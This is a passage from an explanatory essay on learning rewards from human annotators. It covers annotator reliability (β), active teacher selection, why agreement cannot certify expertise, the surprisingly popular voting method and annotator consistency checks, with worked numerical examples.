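The methods above are for weighting answers the learner already has. The most reliable annotator is not always the best one to ask next, because how often an annotator makes mistakes indicates the size of the gap in value between two options. An annotator with β = 1 is right 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. A perfect annotator is right every time whatever the gap, so their answers show only which option is better.

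If the learner is choosing whether to give someone an apple or a banana, it only needs the ranking of the two. But the ranking isn't enough if the learner must choose between a certain banana and a coin toss for an apple or nothing. Suppose nothing is worth 0 and the banana is worth 3.5. If the apple is worth 8, the coin toss is better, because it is worth 4 on average. If the apple is worth 6, the toss is worth only 3 on average, so the banana is better. A perfect annotator ranks the apple above the banana in both cases.

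Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown quantity, shows how much error is useful. One answer's information about the gap is

β² × p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the annotator picks the better option. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contribute little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The next table uses this formula to estimate how many answers the learner needs to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.5:

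| β | Accuracy, gap of 1 | Answers needed, gap of 1 | Accuracy, gap of 3 | Answers needed, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68 | 82% | 107 |
| 1 | 73% | 20 | 95% | 89 |
| 2 | 88% | 10 | 99.8% | 405 |
| 4 | 98% | 14 | over 99.99% | about 41,000 |

For a gap of 1, the annotator with β = 2 is the most informative of the four, and for a gap of 3, the annotator with β = 1 is. In general, the formula gives the highest value for an annotator who is right about 92% of the time on that pair. This limits the result's practical importance, because at the disagreement rates of 23% to 37%, equally reliable annotators with independent errors would be right only about 76% to 87% of the time. On a typical pair, the learner would still gain by asking someone more reliable.

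The best annotator to ask also depends on what the learner already believes. For this reason, less reliable annotators became more useful as learning went on in simulations by Barnett and colleagues. Once the learner is fairly sure which option is better and roughly by how much, an annotator with a β of about 1 can be the most informative. Barnett and colleagues also prove that a learner that asks random questions will eventually find the true reward if every annotator's β is positive and finite.

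In a simulated test, a learner had to work out how much people valued a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Before each of 100 questions, it calculated which of 21 teachers' answers would make its beliefs most accurate on average, then asked that teacher. Over 100 repetitions, this worked better than choosing a teacher at random, always choosing the one with β = 1 or always choosing the one with the highest β (4).

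The scale of the rewards made highly reliable teachers unusually uninformative in this test. With the ranges Barnett and colleagues used, two random restaurants typically differed by about 30 points. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2 would pick the better restaurant 99.8% of the time. Most teachers therefore almost never made a mistake, unlike the annotators in the chatbot projects.

### When an error rate does not reveal the gap

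The learner has to know β to infer the gap from an error rate, because the error rate depends only on the product of β and the gap. An annotator with β = 1 facing a gap of 3 is right 95% of the time, and so is an annotator with β = 3 facing a gap of 1.

A wrong β can lead the learner to rank options wrongly. Suppose A is worth 3 points more than C, and B is worth 2 points more than C. Ann compares A with C and Ben compares B with C, both with β = 1. If the learner uses the correct β for Ben but a β of 2 for Ann, it estimates that A is worth only 1.5 points more than C. It then ranks B above A, although neither annotator's answers were unusual. If Ann and Ben had compared the same pair, the learner could have estimated the ratio of their βs.

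Freedman and colleagues tested that estimate in simulation with two teachers whose βs were 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps, with the larger estimate scaled to 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. That is a typical error of about 0.25, which is large compared with a β of 0.01, though they call the result accurate.

The learner also needs many answers, since a single one cannot reveal an error rate. Repeating a question to the same person may not help, because they may remember their earlier answer. The learner can instead ask several people with known βs, or combine answers about different pairs. Barnett and colleagues' learner could combine answers across pairs because every restaurant's value depended on the same three weights.

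Finally, the mistakes have to become rarer as the gap grows. Someone who presses the wrong button on 5% of questions is right 95% of the time whether the gap is 10 or 100. A learner that assumed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 would infer a gap of about 3 in both cases.

### Choosing between acting and asking

Asking an annotator takes time or money that the learner could spend on the task itself. Freedman and colleagues describe this trade-off as a hidden utility bandit. It extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards.

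At each step, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. Pulling an arm produces an item, such as an apple, and the agent receives the item's value without being told what that value is. Asking a teacher incurs a known penalty, and the teacher compares two randomly chosen items. Each teacher has a known β, and all share the same values. The agent tries to maximize its total reward minus the penalties for asking, with later rewards counting slightly less.

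An answer is worth asking for if it is likely enough to change what the agent does. Suppose each step counts 1% less than the one before, and an answer has a 10% chance of moving the agent to an arm that is better by one point per step. One extra point at every future step is worth 99 points now, so the answer is worth about 9.9 points on average. An answer is worth nothing if the agent would choose the same arm whatever the teacher said.

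Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a probability for each possible set of item values and each possible mix of items from each arm. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of future actions and answers, then takes the action with the highest estimated total. A conventional learner would collect a fixed number of answers, estimate the values once and never ask again.

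### Papers and vaccines

In the first test, a simulated system recommended conferences to a student. Each conference had a different mix of applied, benchmark and theoretical papers, and the system could ask three professors which kinds were more relevant. Their βs were 0, 0.01 and 50. If the system asked a question, it couldn't recommend a conference at that step, but there was no other penalty.

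Over 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each, ATS earned more reward than learners that stopped asking after 50, 100 or 200 steps. Two of those learners found the best conference about as often as ATS did, but spent longer exploring. ATS also estimated the papers' relevance more accurately. That comparison was uneven, though, because the other learners based their estimates on the middle professor, who would pick the more relevant of two kinds of paper only 52% of the time even when the two were 8 points apart.

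A more useful comparison is with a version of ATS that could decide when to ask but not whom, so it got a random professor each time. This version earned less reward and usually failed to identify the best conference. Choosing the teacher mattered a great deal, but probably because it let ATS avoid the useless professors. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the middle professor could sometimes be more informative than the best one. But with β = 0.01, to tell a gap of 8 from a gap of 6, the learner would have to distinguish an accuracy of 52.0% from one of 51.5%, which would take about 40,000 answers.

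When Freedman and colleagues charged for the professors' answers, ATS asked less often as the price rose. It took longer to find the best conference, and its total reward fell slightly.

In the second experiment, the arms were two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, and the "teachers" were tests for infection. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a more accurate RT-PCR test $62. Freedman and colleagues calculated each test's β from published data on how often it detects infections.

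ATS identified the better vaccine and used few tests. The learners with a fixed schedule also identified it, but spent too much on testing. But an agent that chose among the three arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS. This agent learned nothing about which vaccine was better. That knowledge would matter greatly after the trial, but the reward covered only the trial. An agent can undervalue information if its designers leave later uses of that information out of the reward.

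### Always asking the most reliable person

A simpler rule is to send each question to whoever is most reliable on it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman found that this worked much better than asking a random teacher. Their result is compatible with Barnett and colleagues' finding that the same rule can be inferior. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's experiment, β was never above 1 and fell outside each teacher's speciality, so a randomly chosen teacher often knew little about the question. They did not compare the rule with choosing the most informative teacher.

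The rule also ignores cost. If an expert with β = 3 charges ten times as much as a novice with β = 1, the learner can buy one expert answer or ten novice answers. For a gap of 1, the expert is right 95% of the time. A majority of nine novices with independent errors is right about 94% of the time, with money left for a tenth answer. The novices' answers also give more information about the size of the gap. If the novices all learned from the same misleading guide, though, their errors would not be independent and the expert would be the better choice.

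Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the annotator together. Each annotator has a separate β for each subject, such as law or music. The method looks for the combination that most reduces the learner's overall uncertainty about the reward, which amounts to choosing the highest value of

β² × p × (1 − p) × the learner's current uncertainty about the gap.

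The first part is the Fisher information from one answer, and the last part favours subjects where the learner's uncertainty is high. Suppose the best available annotator has β = 2 in law and β = 0.5 in music, and the learner estimates a gap of 1 for a pair in each subject. An answer about law then gives about seven times as much information as an answer about music. But if the learner's uncertainty, measured as a variance, is eight times as large for the music pair, the learner should ask about music.

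Liu, Shi and Sun prove that the policy learned from T answers falls short of the best one by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√T, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many answers. In simulations and tests with language models, their method estimated rewards better than methods that chose only the questions or only the annotators. The proof assumes that the learner knows every β and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In one of the language-model tests, Liu, Shi and Sun estimated the βs from the same annotators' earlier answers.

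Estimating β while choosing whom to ask can make early errors permanent. If an annotator makes two unlucky mistakes at the start, the learner may give them a low β, stop asking them, and never collect the answers that would correct the estimate. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could vary with seniority, education or cultural background, causing the learner to rarely consult some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for such patterns and limiting how unevenly the learner distributes its questions.

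## Why agreement cannot certify expertise

Premise 3 holds that an outsider can measure differences in skill. Without an answer key, a learner has to compare people with one another, so it mostly measures agreement. Agreement is good evidence of skill when most people are competent and make different mistakes. Without those assumptions, very different accounts of who is right can fit the same records.

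### Four ties that the records cannot break

The mildest problem is that choices alone do not fix the scale of β. An error rate depends only on the product of β and the gap in value, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predicted choices the same. If each member of a panel prefers one way of folding a towel to another 88% of the time, the learner cannot tell from the records whether the panel was careful or the question was easy. This does no harm if the learner only needs to rank the folds, but it matters to a designer who wants to know whether the panel is good enough to use. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the wider problem, that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as one that econometrics shares with machine learning.

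A more serious problem is that agreement cannot distinguish a set of accuracies from its mirror image. Suppose two annotators usually agree with each other and disagree with a third. The first two may be right 90% of the time and the third 10%, or the first two may be right 10% of the time and the third 90%, in which case every answer the learner has inferred is backwards. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, any set of records is exactly as probable under one account as under the other. TriTrust rules out the reversed account only by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber inverted ones.

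A single trusted label can usually settle which account is right. If the first two annotators say yes to a question and the third says no, the odds are 729 to 1 for yes under the first account and 729 to 1 for no under the second. But if the source of the label is right only 90% of the time, the label favours one account by about 9 to 1.

Agreement shows how much people's estimates scatter, but not whether they share a bias. Suppose ten people use stopwatches to time a 60-second race from a recording that runs 5% too fast. Their times all fall within 0.2 seconds of 57.1. An eleventh person, who stood beside the track, reports 60.1 and looks like the worst timekeeper compared with the others. A thousand more people with the same recording would only make the wrong time look more certain.

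Shared ignorance can distort an inferred reward in the same way. *Data for IRL* describes a person who takes a long route because they do not know about a shortcut, and a learner that misreads this choice. If nobody in town knows about the shortcut, watching more people will not correct the inference.

Finally, the experts may be a minority. Suppose two specialists and eight amateurs each examine 20 skin lesions. Everyone classifies 12 of them correctly. The other 8 look harmless but are malignant, and only the specialists recognise them. If each person is scored by agreement with the majority, the amateurs get 20 out of 20 and the specialists get 12. With one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer added to each record, as before, each amateur gets a log-odds weight of 3.04 and each specialist gets 0.37. The amateurs outvoted the specialists by 4 to 1 with equal weights, and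 now outvote them by 33 to 1. Repeating the procedure changes nothing, because the weighted vote gives the same answers as before.

According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024), no method that only combines opinions can recover the truth when experts are in the minority. That holds here because the amateurs all make the same mistake. The claim is too strong if the eight amateurs guess at random, because the two specialists would then stand out by repeatedly agreeing. A method such as NUTMEG, which lets each group have its own answers, might detect the two camps but could not show which was right.

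### Anchors

Breaking these ties takes an anchor, meaning something from outside the records that helps to fix who is right:

| Tie | What can break it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A pair of options whose difference in value is known | People's β is different on other questions |
| Mirror image | A trusted label, a known-good demonstrator or an assumption that most people are reliable | The label or assumption is wrong, which reverses every answer |
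| Shared bias | A measured outcome | The measurement has the same bias |
| Expert minority | An outcome or trusted label for a disputed case, or a known specialist | The label is for a case that everyone gets right |

An anchor has to test something the competing accounts disagree about. All ten people would match a hundred trusted labels for ordinary lesions, so those labels would not show who is more skilled. One trusted label for a deceptive lesion would show that the amateurs can be unanimous and wrong. Similarly, an electronic timer at the track would expose the faulty recording, but a professional timekeeper who watched the same recording would not.

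Assuming that the majority is reliable requires no outside evidence and resolves the mirror-image ambiguity, but it also leads a learner to mistake the two specialists for poor judges. Using a demonstrator known to be good avoids that mistake, but someone must first establish that the demonstrator is good, which takes an outcome, a trusted label or another assumption. The calibration questions in the Classical Model and the expert's check in LEOS-IL are both anchors that supply a standard that does not come from agreement.

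### Whether simplicity can replace an anchor

If several explanations fit someone's behaviour, it is natural to hope that the simplest is true. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this may not work. They divide an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. Suppose a driver always brakes late before a bend. All four of these explanations fit:

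| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Aims for the best result but misjudges wet roads | Safety and short journeys are good |
| Brakes late whatever the reward is | Every action is worth 0 |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Braking late is worth 1, anything else 0 |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Braking late is worth −1, anything else 0 |

Any reward function fits the demonstrator's behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores it. Watching the demonstrator in more situations does not solve this problem, even if the learner can eventually predict every action. The learner could do badly as a result. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the learner adopts, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

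They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Once a program describes what the driver does, adding that the driver wants to do exactly that takes little extra code, so the last three explanations are nearly as short as any can be. They argue that the realistic explanation is longer because it must specify the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Adding just two minus signs to any explanation also produces another in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want.

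Critics reply that the realistic explanation could still be the shortest. It is long, but so is any full description of human behaviour, and if goals and biases produce that behaviour, describing them may be the most compact way to describe it. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the opposing claim as a conjecture. They point out that people have long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, but this is weak evidence about the length of an unknown program.

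Small differences in length could also matter. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and if two explanations differ by only two minus signs, changing the language could easily change which one is shorter.

Another objection is that the argument would defeat physics too. A theory that the laws of nature make each observed event happen fits all the evidence, yet physicists find simplicity a good guide. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers part of this objection. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it does not matter in practice which one a physicist uses. The choice matters for a value learner because a reward function and its negative can predict a driver's behaviour equally well, but a car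 that maximized one would do the opposite of a car that maximized the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the task hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they do not learn from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one such assumption, because it rules out people who tend to choose what they like least. Estimates of expertise depend on similar assumptions, since a person's skill is how well their planner serves their reward.

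### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to identify an informed minority's answer without an answer key or any record of past answers. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The analyst then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes, and they expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. More people therefore say no than the group predicted on average, so the rule picks no.

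Votes and confidence alone cannot do this, even with unlimited numbers of perfect reasoners. Prelec and colleagues prove it with simple models of two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
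| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical although the right answers differ, so no formula that uses only those rows can get both questions right.

The rule could also help with the deceptive lesions. Suppose the eight amateurs expect 95% of the group to call a lesion harmless, and the two specialists, who know how deceptive it looks, expect 80%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% call it harmless, so "malignant" wins. Now suppose the two dissenters are cranks, and the other eight know how common the cranks' mistake is. The eight correctly expect 80% to call the lesion harmless, while the cranks expect only 50%. The average prediction is 74%, so "harmless" wins. The rule favours dissenters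 whose view the majority doesn't expect, so it can distinguish specialists from cranks without using anyone's record, but it would favour the cranks if the majority had never heard of their theory.

The proof for two answers assumes a very large group whose members know how the votes would split if each answer were true. It also assumes that they reason correctly from this knowledge and their own evidence. With more than two answers, the people who choose an answer must believe in it more strongly than those who choose another. Even then, the rule finds only the answer that the group's evidence best supports, so it cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that such methods assume people do not care which answer wins. Someone who does care could help an answer by predicting too few votes for it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest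 paying people for accurate predictions and for choosing answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

In their experiments, which covered 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer for state capitals but only 14% fewer for general knowledge. The capitals test suited the rule especially well because every question named the state's largest city, a tempting wrong answer. In the art test, panels were reluctant to call anything expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected this by requiring only about a quarter of the votes for a high price.

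Results for future events are less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with a majority vote on sports and elections. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Events | Who predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All the students | 53.9 | 51.4 |
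| 216 American football games | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| 110 US election races | Everyone | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| 110 US election races | Self-declared experts | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| 110 US election races | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games | A group made up largely of keen fans | 65.9 | 67.3 |

The rule helped quiz-tested experts and keen fans, but the gains were two to seven events per study and could easily be luck. It also worked best after the researchers had used a test to find the knowledgeable people, which is the step it might have replaced. Lee, Danileiko and Vi report in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"* that a coding error affected the results for self-declared experts in an earlier football study. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied the rule to language models' answers, where it did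 worse than a majority vote.

A learner could apply the rule by asking annotators how many others would make the same choice. The rule makes sense only for questions with a right answer. If ninety of the hundred drivers prefer a comfortable ride but everyone expects ninety-five to prefer it, speed is surprisingly popular. This shows only that people underestimated how many drivers like speed, which is not a reason to drive faster.

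### Credentials, reputation and confidence

When there are no tests, analysts often rely on indirect signs of expertise. Hanea and colleagues advise against weighting people by self-ratings, peer ratings or citations, and recommend past performance on similar questions instead. Peer ratings and citations are also votes, but on people or papers rather than answers. If the eight amateurs rated each colleague by how often that colleague agreed with them, the two specialists would come last.

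Credentials can indicate a group's skill. In the art study, price estimates rose significantly with the true price for 14 of 20 professionals, compared with 5 of 20 graduate students who had never studied art. But a weight based on job title alone would have been wrong for six of the professionals and five of the students, more than a quarter of the participants.

The evidence on confidence is mixed. In the forecasting tournament, narrow ranges were not a reliable sign of accuracy or good calibration. Yet Prelec and colleagues' figures imply that weighting votes by confidence led to about 15% fewer errors than a simple majority. These findings can both be true if people know which of their own answers are least reliable, but confident people are no more accurate than hesitant ones. Confidence would then be useful for weighting a person's answers against one another but not for deciding whom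 to trust.

Self-declared expertise carried some information in the election study. Individually, the self-declared experts were right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole sample and 67% for the top quiz scorers. Their majority vote was less accurate than the whole sample's, but only about seven of them predicted each race, against 63 to 76 people in the whole sample. The poor result may be due more to the small number of votes than to a lack of knowledge.

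Hanea and colleagues found that participants' activity in the tournament was a better sign of skill. Those who commented more, and who shared and read more sources, made more accurate forecasts. Measuring activity could be a useful substitute for a test, at least until participants learn that commenting increases their weight.

### Consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested their consistency checks on two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rate chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. They compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

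One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference, and in 14 had made one up on the spot. These classifications are also judgements, and there is no outside standard to check them against.

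Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. But the scale may explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent, so the filter may favour strict raters. The data don't show that the strict raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

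Besides consistent mistakes, these checks miss annotators who consistently apply a different criterion. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be perfectly consistent while they disagree about almost every answer. A low score is still a reason to check an annotator or reword the question.

### What a calibration question about values could be

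A calibration question needs an answer that does not depend on the people taking the test. For questions about values, the easiest approach is for the designers to label some examples themselves and score annotators by agreement, but this measures conformity to the designers. Suppose 70% of the public finds a certain kind of joke acceptable and the designers label it offensive. Annotators who share the public's view will lose marks on every such joke, and weighting by score will remove the majority's opinion from the data. That is appropriate in Coyne's extension role, where annotators stand in for the designers, but it defeats the purpose of the other two roles. Restricting the test to cases that almost nobody disputes could catch careless annotators, but like the ordinary lesions, it would reveal nothing about who judges disputed cases well.

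Another possible standard is the person's own later endorsement. An annotator could review their earlier choices after a month, with more information and time to think, and say which they still accept. This respects the person's own values and can catch both slips and temptation, as when the addict in *Data for IRL* takes a drug despite caring about their health.

The later judgement may be no better than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They also describe a study in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles after researchers argued for one answer. An annotator who later rejects two choices out of ten may have made two early mistakes, changed values or been swayed by a persuasive interviewer, while one who never reconsiders anything would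 get a perfect score. *Data for IRL* warns that manipulation can alter values too, so a system that influenced its users could cause them to give the endorsement it is judged by.

Factual sub-questions are more promising, because many value judgements depend on checkable facts. Suppose annotators agree that taking a bend fast gains 1 point for the time saved and loses 10 if it makes a passenger sick. If they think the chance of sickness is 5%, the expected value of going fast is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so they approve. If the true chance is 20%, the expected value is 1 − 2 = −1, and by their own values they should object. Analysts could use the Classical Model to test how well people estimate such risks, then give the best estimators more weight on the risk and everyone equal weight on how bad sickness is. For questions about what a community finds offensive, analysts could score annotators' answers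 against a survey of that community.

The objection is that knowing the facts does not show that a person has good values. A torturer may know better than anyone how much a technique hurts. If analysts used factual scores to weight people's whole judgements, they would repeat the car company's mistake of letting ten expert drivers choose the speed for everyone. The division between facts and values can also be disputed, since someone has to decide whether mild queasiness counts as sickness before anyone can measure how often sickness occurs.
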